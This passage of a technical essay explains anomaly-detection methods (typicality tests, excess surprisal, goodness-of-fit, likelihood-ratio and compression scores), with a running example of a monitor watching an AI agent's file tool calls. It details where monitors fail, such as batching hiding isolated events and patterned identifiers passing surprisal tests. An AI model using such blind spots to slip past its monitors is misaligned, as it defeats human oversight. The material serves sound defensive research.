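By the asymptotic equipartition property, the average surprisal converges to H as N grows. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the surprisals of independent draws are themselves independent and have mean H. For large enough N, the typical set has a probability above 1 − ε, and its members are all roughly equally likely. The set can still contain a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. With ε at 0.2 bits, the typical set for the 100 flips consists of the sequences with 4 to 16 tails, which have a combined probability of 97% but make up about one in a trillion of the possible sequences.

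A single input can also be typical or not if it has many parts. One draw from a Gaussian in d dimensions is the same as d draws from a one-dimensional bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation in each dimension and r the distance from the centre, the surprisal is within ε nats of the entropy when

½ |d − r²/σ²| ≤ ε

This is a thin shell with a radius of σ√d. In the earlier example with 3,072 dimensions, the radius is about 55 and the surprisal of normal inputs has a standard deviation of 39 nats. Samples from the narrower source Q have an average surprisal 1,152 nats below the normal mean, a gap of more than 29 standard deviations. A two-sided test therefore catches almost every sample from Q.

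### The test of 2019

Nobody can work out the typical set of a large neural network by hand. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, replaced it with a test that needs only the model's likelihoods. The test judges a batch of M inputs, which may be a single one, in four steps:

1. Average the surprisal over the training set. This is the estimate of the entropy.
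2. Average the surprisal of the M new inputs, and take the absolute difference from the estimate.
3. Draw many random batches of size M, with replacement, from normal data that the model did not train on. Compute the same difference for each batch, and set the threshold at the value that 99% of them do not exceed. Statisticians call this kind of resampling the bootstrap.
4. Flag the new batch if its difference exceeds the threshold.

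The first and third steps happen before the monitor starts work, so the only substantial cost afterwards is computing likelihoods.

A model's entropy is defined as the average surprisal of the samples it generates, not of its training data. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried using generated samples, but detection was markedly worse. In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss (2024) found that the two averages can be far apart. GANs are image generators trained against a second network that tries to tell their output from real pictures. They don't provide likelihoods, so Friedman and Weiss added slight noise to the output and estimated the likelihoods by simulation. They set the test's limits so that 95% of batches of 50 generated images passed. The training images failed for every GAN they examined, and pictures of house numbers sometimes came closer to passing than the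 training images did.

A monitor that takes its expected surprisal from generated samples could therefore reject the model's own training data. Using the training average avoids this problem, but the test then checks whether new scores resemble those of normal data, not whether inputs belong to the model's typical set. Inputs can pass this test even if the model fits the normal data badly.

The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test detected. The letters come from NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. The false positive rate was between 0 and 5% throughout.

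| Model and training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, clothing | digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Variational autoencoder, clothing | digits | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| Variational autoencoder, clothing | letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |
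| Glow, CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

A batch of ten house-number images is enough for the typicality test to detect the reversal that made plain likelihood fail. On batches of ten or more, an ordinary t-test on the average surprisal did almost as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from setting both an upper and a lower limit, and little from the bootstrap.

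The test also failed clearly in some cases. PixelCNN gave letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothing, so larger batches did not help. With CIFAR-10 as the normal set, the test using Glow caught only about 20% of batches from the similar CIFAR-100, even with 150 images per batch. It did worse still using a Glow model trained on celebrities' faces. The average surprisal of CIFAR photographs was closer to the training average than that of new faces was, so any threshold that caught the photographs would also have rejected the faces.

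### Excess surprisal in sequences

A model of text or of logs makes a fresh prediction at every position, so the expected surprisal changes along the way. After "the capital of France is" the next word is nearly certain, while after "my name is" it could be any of thousands. Let s_t be the surprisal of the token at position t. Let h_t be the conditional entropy, the surprisal the model expected there given everything before it, and v_t the variance around that expectation. The standardized score of the sequence is

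z = Σ (s_t − h_t) / √(Σ v_t)

If the sequence follows the model's predictions, each difference averages zero whatever tokens came before. The positive and negative differences then largely cancel, and in a long sequence z usually stays within two or three units of zero. The output probabilities that the model already produces are enough to compute h_t and v_t. The test can therefore use the tokens of one long record in place of a batch of separate inputs.

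Detectors of machine-written text have used this comparison. Fast-DetectGPT (Bao et al., 2023) uses essentially this score with the sign reversed, and classifies a text as machine-written if it is much more predictable than expected under the model. Binoculars (Hans et al., 2024) uses a ratio instead of a difference, dividing the text's average surprisal under one model by the average surprisal that model would assign to a second model's predictions. Without some such correction, a detector without access to the prompt can mistake machine-written text for human writing when the prompt is unusual. For example, a model prompted to write about a capybara astrophysicist produces text with high surprisal. Both methods look for text that is too predictable, but a monitor of normal operation has reason to flag large deviations in either direction.

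### Excess surprisal in the running example

For the agent that reads, writes and deletes files, the expected surprisal of the tool choice is 0.48 bits, with a standard deviation of 1.00 bits. Each random identifier adds 32 bits to the expected surprisal.

| Step | Content | Surprisal | Expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | read, three fresh identifiers | 96.15 | 96.48 | −0.33 |
| B | delete, no identifiers | 9.97 | 0.48 | +9.49 |
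| C | read, three all-zero identifiers | 96.15 | 96.48 | −0.33 |

The deletion had the lowest raw score of the three, but it is now about 9.5 standard deviations above expectation. A threshold of 5 bits flags every deletion and nothing else, for a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 10% or more for raw surprisal in the earlier example.

Limits on both sides also help detect the agent that stops writing and deleting and only reads, which a monitor that flags only high surprisal would miss. Each read scores 0.33 bits below expectation, too little to be informative in a single step. But the total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of steps, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root, so z reaches −3 after 84 reads in a row.

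Step C gets the same score as step A, and a longer record does not help distinguish them. All identifiers have the same surprisal, so the excess and its variance are always zero. Every possible sequence of identifiers, including a million zeros in a row, belongs to the typical set of a uniform source.

### Unfamiliar data with the expected surprisal

Critics of typicality tests object that many kinds of unfamiliar data have about the expected surprisal, as the zeros do. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian are each moved onto a diagonal line without changing their distance from the centre. The new points look very different from the old ones, but they have the same densities and therefore the same typicality scores.

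The test can do worse than guessing. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) applied it to single images using a continuous flow, which maps an image to its code gradually rather than through a fixed number of layers. With CIFAR-10 as the normal set, the AUROC against celebrities' faces was 0.421. CIFAR-10 contains both very plain and very busy pictures, so its surprisals spread widely. The faces' surprisals clustered near the middle of that range, which made the faces look more typical than many CIFAR-10 pictures. The test rated CIFAR-10 pictures with flat backgrounds as the most anomalous.

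The overlap depends on the model as well as the data. The variational autoencoder detected 99% of pairs of letters, while PixelCNN detected 1%. But to pick the right model, a monitor's owner would have to know what the unfamiliar data look like. It is more useful to compute something besides the likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues used the same PixelCNN to compare images through the gradients of its likelihood, they detected every batch of ten letters. The network did respond differently to letters and clothing, but the likelihood alone did not preserve the difference. On digits, however, the gradient comparison detected only 27% of batches of ten, while the typicality test detected all of them.

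### Single inputs and batches

One input's score may not be enough to identify it as unfamiliar, even when unfamiliar and normal inputs have different average scores. Suppose the scores of unfamiliar inputs average 2 standard deviations from the normal mean. A threshold strict enough for a low false positive rate will miss most of them. Averaging the scores of 25 unfamiliar inputs cuts the standard deviation to a fifth, so their average lies 10 of these smaller standard deviations from the normal mean and is easy to detect.

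But this calculation assumes that the whole batch comes from the unfamiliar source. A single unfamiliar input among 24 normal ones moves the average by one twenty-fifth of its own deviation, or 0.4 standard deviations of the batch average. Batching therefore helps detect lasting changes, such as a drifting sensor or an agent that starts behaving differently, but hides isolated events. Zhang and colleagues add that a safeguard deciding whether a classifier should process an input has to judge each input separately.

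The test still corrects the worst reversals on single images. In experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, it raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.790 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. But it performs worse than plain likelihood where plain likelihood was already right. For the flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.980 to 0.954, because the test also counts unusually predictable house numbers as anomalies.

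### Whether the typical set is an arbitrary choice

Zhang and colleagues object to the usual argument for the test, which is that the typical set is small and carries nearly all the probability, so anything outside it is suspect. They point out that other sets have the same two properties. Their example is long sequences from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. All heads is the most likely sequence but lies outside the typical set. Replacing one particular sequence in the set that has 75% heads with all heads keeps the set the same size and raises its probability, since with 100 flips all heads is about 850 billion times as likely as the sequence it replaced. By the usual argument, the monitor should now accept all heads and flag the removed sequence, although nothing distinguishes that sequence from the ones that stayed in.

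The smallest set that carries a given share of the probability always consists of the most likely outcomes. A monitor that flags only high surprisal accepts this set. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the typical set is not the smallest, and note only that its size is of the same order. Zhang and colleagues grant that the typical set is special in that its members have nearly equal probability, but see no reason why this should matter for detecting anomalies.

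A better defence is based on the possible faults. A stuck sensor produces 100 heads every time, and an agent caught in a loop produces something close to that, but hardly any fault produces one particular irregular sequence with 75 heads. All heads deserves an alarm because a plausible alternative explains it much better than the normal source does, and the typical set happens to exclude it. The choice is then no longer arbitrary, but it depends on an assumption about which faults are likely that is not part of the definition of the typical set.

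Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to errors in the models' density estimates and see the test as a workaround. The pictures that a model wrongly favours have unusually low surprisal, so the test catches them by measuring their distance from the average. If this account is right, the test is useful for today's models but should be needed less as models improve. Zhang and colleagues also suggest refining the test by learning how often each level of likelihood occurs in normal data and flagging the rare levels. This helps if normal scores form two clusters, because a score in the gap between them can be close to the average and still be unusual.

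### Tests that use more than the surprisal

For a Gaussian, the typicality test uses only a point's distance from the centre. It reduces all 3,072 numbers in the code of a small photograph to that distance, so a point at about the expected distance passes even if its numbers follow an obvious pattern. Several later tests keep more of the information in the code.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treat an image as a long sequence and predict each value from the ones before it. On normal images the prediction errors, or residuals, should be uncorrelated, because a good model has already used any pattern that would link them. On unfamiliar images some pattern is left over. For a sequence of d residuals, scaled to the same variance, the test computes

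Q = d × (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²)

where ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring residuals, ρ₂ the correlation between residuals two places apart, and so on. Chance alone contributes about 1 per term. A true correlation of just 0.1 contributes about 31 in an image with 3,072 values. For pictures, Wang and colleagues keep only the terms that compare each pixel with those directly above and below it, since the others mostly add noise.

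They also construct an outlier to show that being an outlier differs from being atypical. Its first two values are a random point on a circle with radius √2, and all later values repeat these two in turn. The average squared value is exactly 1, as expected for standard Gaussian noise, so the outlier lies on the shell. Checking the correlation between values two places apart immediately identifies it as an outlier.

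The score-and-curvature test of Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, is for diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. In doing so they learn the score, which gives the direction in which the log-density rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The test divides the squared length of the score by the curvature, a measure of how quickly the score changes around the input:

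T(x) = ‖score‖² / curvature

For data from the model's own distribution, the two quantities have the same average, so T should be near 1. For a Gaussian, T equals r²/(dσ²), which is 1 on the shell and 0 at the centre. Samples from the narrow source Q in the earlier example would score about 0.25. With real models, T is not as close to 1, so Barkley and colleagues learn how T is distributed on normal data and flag values that are rare there. They do this at two noise levels and keep the more anomalous result. The test takes about as much computation as four passes through the network, compared with 1,000 passes for computing the likelihood with the same kind of model.

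Bomatter and colleagues test whether the numbers in an image's code look like independent draws from a bell curve, as a flow is trained to make them. They use two tests. The first, the Anderson–Darling test, compares the distribution of the numbers with the bell curve. The second splits the code into waves of different frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their strengths by the mean strength. Pure noise gives a ratio of 1, and a regular pattern gives a higher ratio because a few frequencies dominate. The monitor ranks both results against those of normal images and uses the more extreme rank. The designer can set the false positive rate using only normal data.

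The table compares the single-image AUROC of each new test with that of a two-sided likelihood test from the same paper. Each column heading lists the normal set first.

| Paper and test | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | Faces, CIFAR-10 | Faces, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: two-sided likelihood | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues: residual correlation | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
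| Barkley and colleagues: typicality | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.634 | 0.982 |
| Barkley and colleagues: score and curvature | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.925 | 0.994 |
| Bomatter and colleagues: typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Bomatter and colleagues: goodness of fit | 0.946 | 0.671 | 0.910 | 0.986 |

The new test does better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Comparing rows from different papers is much riskier. With CIFAR-10 as the normal set and faces as the unfamiliar one, scores for two-sided tests range from 0.421 to 0.848, depending on the model and image preparation. Resizing alone can determine the result. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging an image blurs it, and the detector was apparently detecting the blur.

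Each test also has its own weaknesses. With TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as the normal set, the residual test that used a deep network scored 0.62 against house numbers, while the two-sided likelihood test scored 0.93. When Wang and colleagues replaced the network with a simple linear model, equivalent to one large Gaussian, the residual test reached 0.99 on the same pair. The linear model's plain likelihood showed the same reversal as the deep networks, with an AUROC of 0.02 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The linear model's success raises doubts about the benchmarks, because if simple correlations between pixels are enough to separate two sets of images, a high score on them doesn't show that a detector responds to the images' content.

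Barkley and colleagues used one diffusion model, trained on faces, for every pair of datasets. When faces were the unfamiliar set, the model had already been trained on them, and only the distribution of T came from the normal images. A deployed monitor would not have that advantage. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, their test scored 0.477, no better than guessing, and the typicality test scored 0.548.

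Barkley and colleagues also tried the test on records of simulated robots, which list the robot's state, its action, the next state and the reward. The test perfectly separated a humanoid that had learned to stand from one that had learned to walk, although the same physics governed both. On a second benchmark with three kinds of robot, it was less reliable at distinguishing a half-trained four-legged robot from an expert one. For the other two robots, training the model on the most varied records consistently gave weaker detectors than training it on narrower ones. They think this happened because the varied records included noisy behaviour from early training, which overlapped with the behaviour the detector had to flag.

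Bomatter and colleagues also tested 19 kinds of image damage, such as blur, fog and compression. Their goodness-of-fit test averaged 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the typicality test. The largest gain was on JPEG compression, from 0.44 to 0.97, but on reduced contrast the goodness-of-fit test did worse, at 0.60 against 0.69. It also flags some harmless pictures with plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn large areas of flat background into proper noise, even in normal images.

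A goodness-of-fit test can also catch step C in the running example. Its three identifiers contain 96 bits, and if they were random, about 48 would be ones, with a standard deviation of 4.9. Step C has none, which is 9.8 standard deviations too few, while the fresh identifiers of step A almost always pass. But someone has to choose to count the ones. Identifiers whose bits alternate between 0 and 1 have the right number of ones, so catching them requires a correlation test. A copy of an earlier random identifier would usually pass both tests.

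## Reference models and corrections for complexity

Counting the ones in an identifier catches a broken generator because broken generators often produce too many zeros. More generally, a monitor can compare how well its own model and a rival explanation predict an input.

### Improbable events and rival explanations

*Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?* (Baras, 2019) compares two dice that look fair. In ten rolls, one gives 1642346124 and the other gives 5555555555. A fair die produces each sequence with a probability of about one in 60 million, so both have a surprisal of 25.85 bits, but only the second makes people doubt the die.

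In 1982 the philosopher Paul Horwich proposed a criterion that separates the two cases. An event that seems improbable in the assumed circumstances is surprising only if it makes those circumstances much less probable. This happens when a different view of the circumstances would make the event highly probable. That alternative may seem implausible at first, but according to the summary in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012), it must not be extremely improbable. Ten fives are surprising because a loaded die would credibly explain them, whereas no ordinary defect would explain 1642346124.

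Baras points out that the criterion contains two conditions that can come apart. In one of Baras's examples, an event lowers the probability of an assumption from 0.9 to 0.5, although the only rival gives the event a probability of just 0.005. In another, a rival gives the event a probability of 0.9, but the rival's own probability was only 0.001 beforehand, so the original assumption keeps a probability of 0.91. Bayes' rule connects the two conditions:

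odds of the rival after the event = odds before × (probability of the event under the rival / its probability under the assumption)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is 9 in the first example and about 99 in the second. It measures the evidence the event provides, separately from how plausible the rival was beforehand.

A rival explanation for the ten fives is a die that always lands on the same face, with each face equally likely to be that one. This die produces ten fives with probability 1/6, about 10 million times the fair die's probability. If one die in a million is loaded like this, the odds after ten fives are about ten to one that the die is loaded. One could also explain 1642346124 with a die built to produce exactly that sequence. But there are about 60 million such possible dice, one for each sequence, and dividing the prior probability among them cancels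 the explanation's whole advantage over the fair die.

Philosophers still disagree about surprise. *A Surprise for Horwich* argues that the criterion misses important features of surprise, and *What Makes Something Surprising?* proposes an account based on significance. *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* denies that even a run of 92 heads is surprising. A monitor needs only the evidence, which Baras separates from the feeling of surprise. Somebody who wins a million dollars in a lottery, for example, is very surprised but has no reason to think that the draw was anything but chance.

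### What the likelihood ratio cancels

Let m(x) be the probability or density of an input x under the monitor's model M, and r(x) the same under a reference model R, which stands for the rival explanations. The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

S(x) = log₂ [r(x) / m(x)] = surprisal under M − surprisal under R

For inputs from any source Q, both surprisals contain the entropy of Q, so it drops out of the average:

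average S = [H(Q) + KL(Q‖M)] − [H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)] = KL(Q‖M) − KL(Q‖R)

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give this as a reason why likelihood ratios have worked well on images. The earliest use of these ratios to detect novelty that they know of is in Bishop's 1994 paper, which also proposed flagging inputs with low density.

Expected randomness cancels in the ratio because no model can predict it. A fresh 32-bit identifier adds 32 bits to both surprisals if both models treat it as uniform. Static among photographs does not cancel, because the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned random pixels 15.77 bits per value, while a reference that treats all 256 levels as equally likely assigns them 8. The choice of coordinates does cancel, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. The ratio is therefore the same whether a factory records its tiles by side length or by area.

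In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian example, normal data have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension and the unfamiliar source has 0.5. The reference here is an equal mixture of four Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. The mixture's density is always at least a quarter of its best-fitting component's density, so using the mixture instead of that component alone adds at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to the surprisal. Unfamiliar samples then score about 976 nats on average and normal samples about −1.39. The ratio therefore corrects the order of almost every pair that plain likelihood got wrong, which was nearly all of them.

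But the components of this reference differ only in width. Suppose another source matches normal data except that its first coordinate has shifted by 30 standard deviations. Plain surprisal rises by 450 nats on average, more than 11 times its normal standard deviation, so a monitor that uses plain surprisal would easily catch the change. However, the component with a standard deviation of 1 still fits these inputs better than the other three do, so the inputs score −1.39, the same as normal data.

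For unfamiliar inputs to score higher than normal inputs on average, the models have to satisfy

KL(Q‖M) − KL(Q‖R) > KL(P‖M) − KL(P‖R)

where P is the normal source. In other words, the reference's advantage over the monitor's model must be larger on unfamiliar data than on normal data. If the threshold is zero, the reference has to fit the unfamiliar data better outright.

### Code length as the reference

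Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, used an ordinary image compressor as the reference. A lossless compressor that needs L(x) bits for an input corresponds to a model that gives the input a probability of 2^(−L(x)). The score is therefore the surprisal minus the code length, both in bits per dimension:

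S(x) = −log₂ m(x) − L(x)

Ideally, L(x) would be the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that outputs x. No algorithm can compute this in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper bound. Serrà and colleagues tried three image formats (PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF) and didn't count the file headers.

They chose this correction because likelihood closely followed complexity. In one experiment, they averaged random pixels over larger and larger blocks until only a flat shade remained, and the likelihood under Glow rose as the images became simpler. Across twelve sets of images, the correlation between likelihood and code length was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on clothing. Including flat shades and pure noise probably strengthened these correlations. But code length alone ranked house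 numbers about as badly as surprisal did, with an AUROC of 0.077 compared with 0.083.

The table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor. The two-sided test is a typicality test on single images.

| Unfamiliar images | Glow: surprisal | Glow: two-sided | Glow: compression score | PixelCNN++: surprisal | PixelCNN++: compression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shades | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
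| Digits | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.585 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

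The compression score corrects the reversal on simple images and also helps with faces, which the two-sided test missed. It helps much less on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with PixelCNN++ it does worse than plain surprisal on TinyImageNet. Both datasets share some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so their images are only partly unfamiliar.

Even the gain on CIFAR-100 is smaller than it looks. Serrà and colleagues used the models' own training images as the normal cases. Glow's AUROC for new CIFAR-10 images against these was 0.618, although it should have been 0.5. Part of the 0.736 on CIFAR-100 therefore probably reflects whether Glow had trained on an image rather than what kind of image it was. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC was 0.514 for new CIFAR-10 images and 0.535 for CIFAR-100 images, so the score barely distinguished the two sets.

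Results also depend on the compressor. For a Glow model trained on images of clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, JPEG2000 gave the highest AUROC, 0.974, although FLIF almost always produced the smallest files. This is consistent with the condition above, because a compressor that wastes many bits on normal images and few on unfamiliar ones can separate them better than a compressor that is efficient on both. But a monitor's owner cannot find out which compressor will separate them best without examples of the unfamiliar data.

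### References trained on images

A 2019 method by Ren and colleagues trains a second generative model as the reference. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) describes this model as trained on normal images in which random values have replaced some of the pixels. The replacement should obscure the objects but preserve the general character of the background, so that the ratio cancels the background and leaves the objects. The method needs no outside data. Serrà and colleagues object that it requires tuning two settings and that both models have to capture the background equally well.

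The published AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 was 0.912, but later attempts got much lower values. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.298 with a variational autoencoder, and *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) reports 0.542 with a flow. With house numbers as the normal set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, the two papers report 0.979 and 0.015 respectively. These two figures add up to almost 1, so one of the papers may have read the score in the wrong direction.

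Choi and colleagues tested how much the method depends on the kind of damage. They trained on CIFAR-10 and used faces of varying brightness as the unfamiliar pictures. With random-pixel damage, the AUROC rose from 0.010 for the darkest faces to 0.870 for the brightest. With blurring, it fell from 0.941 to 0.004 over the same range. A dark face is as unfamiliar to a model of CIFAR-10 as a bright one, so choosing a type of damage means implicitly assuming which novelties will appear.

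In 2020 Schirrmeister and colleagues used a general model of images as the reference. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem say it was trained on 80 million small pictures. A general model predicts the smooth areas and edges that most pictures share about as well as the monitor's model does, so the effects of these features on the two models' scores largely cancel. In the comparison by Osada and colleagues, this was the only one of five earlier methods with an AUROC above 0.60 on every unfamiliar set. With CIFAR-10 as the normal set, it reached 0.751 on house numbers and 0.941 on faces. But the method requires a very large collection that contains something like the unfamiliar data, and people monitoring private logs or unusual sensors rarely have one.

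### When the correction makes detection worse

Li and colleagues object that methods designed to fix the reversal often do worse than plain likelihood where plain likelihood already worked. For the compression score, this happens because it subtracts the code length. The subtraction changes the average gap in score between unfamiliar and normal inputs by the average code length of normal inputs minus that of unfamiliar ones, so the gap shrinks when the unfamiliar inputs are more complex. A monitor trained on house numbers detects CIFAR-10 photographs partly because photographs have higher entropy. Subtracting the code length removes this advantage, as well as the disadvantage that arises when the two datasets are swapped.

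In their experiments with a variational autoencoder and PNG, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 from 0.249 to 0.757. With the sets swapped, it lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.999 to 0.993. It lowered the AUROC more for faces, from 0.572 to 0.507 with CIFAR-10 as the normal set and from 0.582 to 0.499 with CIFAR-100. Greater complexity may not explain these larger losses, because in the data of Serrà and colleagues, faces were slightly easier to compress than CIFAR-10 photographs, and the score improved detection of faces.

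Osada and colleagues found a far larger loss. They used Glow with JPEG2000, and when house numbers were the normal set, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 photographs was only 0.081. Entropy cancels on average, so this suggests that JPEG2000 is less efficient on photographs than on house numbers, by enough to outweigh Glow's poor fit to photographs. The two papers used different models and different compressors, so it is unclear which choice caused the disagreement. Results can differ even when the model and compressor are the same. Using Glow and JPEG2000 with CIFAR-10 as the normal set, Serrà and colleagues reported 0.875 on TinyImageNet, while Osada and colleagues reported 0.360.

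Li and colleagues measure complexity by the number of components needed to reconstruct an image to a fixed accuracy. Their correction rates an input as more normal as its complexity approaches the average for normal data, and less normal as its complexity rises past that average. Alone, the correction reached 0.878 for house numbers against CIFAR-10 but only 0.341 for digits against clothing, where the PNG score reached 0.990. They then combined it with a better model of the autoencoder's codes, and the result matched or beat plain likelihood on all ten pairs in their main comparison. However, the combined score is no longer a likelihood ratio, so entropy does not cancel exactly.

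Osada and colleagues treat complexity as a second measurement. They record the code length of each normal image and the density of its code under the flow, learn which pairs of values are common, and treat images with rare pairs as suspect. Density alone could not separate house numbers from CIFAR-10, and code length alone could not separate faces from it, but the two measurements together separated both. With ResFlow, the AUROC was 0.935 on house numbers and 0.999 on faces, compared with 0.941 and 0.528 for the compression score in the same study. This is a typicality test with two variables, so it doesn't need a reference that fits the novelty. It can still miss novel images with ordinary values of both. With house numbers as the normal set, the ResFlow version had an AUROC below 0.60 on pictures of towers.

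### A limit on false alarms for discrete data

Logs and tool calls consist of discrete symbols, and for such data the compression score has a guarantee. Suppose normal data follow a distribution p, and the monitor's designer fixes a code before seeing the data to be judged. Let L(x) be the length of the codeword for x.

Kraft's inequality says that if a decoder can always tell where one codeword ends and the next begins, then the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all x is at most 1. For normal data, the average of the ratio 2^(−L(x)) / p(x) is therefore

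Σ p(x) × 2^(−L(x)) / p(x) = Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches 2^k with a probability of at most 2^(−k). The ratio reaches 2^k exactly when the surprisal exceeds the code length by at least k bits, so

P[ −log₂ p(x) − L(x) ≥ k ] ≤ 2^(−k)

A threshold of 17 bits keeps the false positive rate below 1 in 131,000, which is stricter than the 1 in 100,000 required in Axelsson's example. The designer can set this threshold without any normal data. The same proof works for two densities in the same coordinates, because the reference density also integrates to 1.

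The designer can try many codes and keep the shortest result, provided the code length includes the bits needed to identify the chosen code. For a thousand equally favoured codes, that is 10 bits. Leaving these bits out would be like inventing a special die for every sequence.

The guarantee's main weakness is that it needs the true probability of normal data, and a monitor has only a model's estimate. If the model gives normal data too little probability, the score rises on average by the divergence. On an image with 3,072 values, an error of 0.01 bits per value adds about 31 bits, which exceeds the 17-bit threshold. The compressor's inefficiency may offset this error, but the proof doesn't ensure that it will. The guarantee is better suited to records with few symbols, because a monitor can estimate their probabilities well.

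### Randomness deficiency and atypical sequences

Algorithmic information theory takes the compression score to its limit by using the shortest program that produces an outcome. The outcome's randomness deficiency is its surprisal minus the length of that program (its Kolmogorov complexity), both given the assumed distribution. In *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019) propose that randomness deficiency explains human surprise, with people being surprised when they find a pattern where they expected only noise.

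One of their examples is the Bulgarian lottery, which drew the same six numbers twice in a row in 2009. Officials insisted that manipulation was impossible, but a commission still investigated. If a lottery draws six numbers from 42, each result has a surprisal of 22.3 bits. A code that reserves one bit for "same as last time" gives a repeat a score of 22.3 − 1 = 21.3 bits. This is strong evidence against chance in a single draw, but there are so many lottery draws around the world that a repeat somewhere is much less remarkable.

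Any fixed compressor is a program, so the Kolmogorov complexity of a string exceeds the length of the compressor's output by at most a constant. A high enough compression score therefore proves that a pattern exists, but a low score does not rule one out.

The constant matters for short data. Maguire and colleagues compare 30 zeros with 30 irregular coin flips and point out that "Print thirty zeros" has only 18 characters. But in ordinary 8-bit text, those characters are 144 bits, more than the 30 bits they replace. For 3,000 zeros, the phrase would be only slightly longer but would replace 3,000 bits.

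Sabeti and Høst-Madsen's 2019 atypicality criterion applies a similar idea to sequences of bits. According to Serrà and colleagues, a sequence is atypical under this criterion if a code suited to that sequence alone needs fewer bits than the best code for typical sequences. For example, a code for 100 coin flips can first give the number of tails, which takes 6.7 bits, and then identify the sequence among those with that many tails. A sequence with ten tails needs 50.6 bits in total, compared with 100 under the model of a fair coin, so its score, the number of bits saved, is 49.4. A sequence with 50 tails needs 103 bits and scores −3.

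The same code would expose the swapped coin from the first section, but it can exploit only an imbalance between heads and tails, so strictly alternating flips also score −3. Serrà and colleagues add that the published method is hard to use with generative models because it relies on strong assumptions about the form of the data.

### The running example with a reference code

A very simple code is enough for the agent's steps. It assigns each of the three tools a code length of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the step carries identifiers, one more bit marks whether they are described as a single repeated byte, which takes 8 bits, or written out in full.

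| Step | Content | Surprisal | Code length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | read, three fresh identifiers | 96.15 | 98.58 | −2.43 |
| B | delete, no identifiers | 9.97 | 1.58 | +8.38 |
| C | read, three all-zero identifiers | 96.15 | 10.58 | +85.57 |

Both deviations now stand out from the harmless step. The fresh identifiers take 96 bits under both the model and the code, so the two amounts cancel. The all-zero identifiers of step C, which excess surprisal could not distinguish from fresh ones, now produce the highest score by far. Identifiers whose bits alternate between 0 and 1 get the same score, because they also repeat a single byte.

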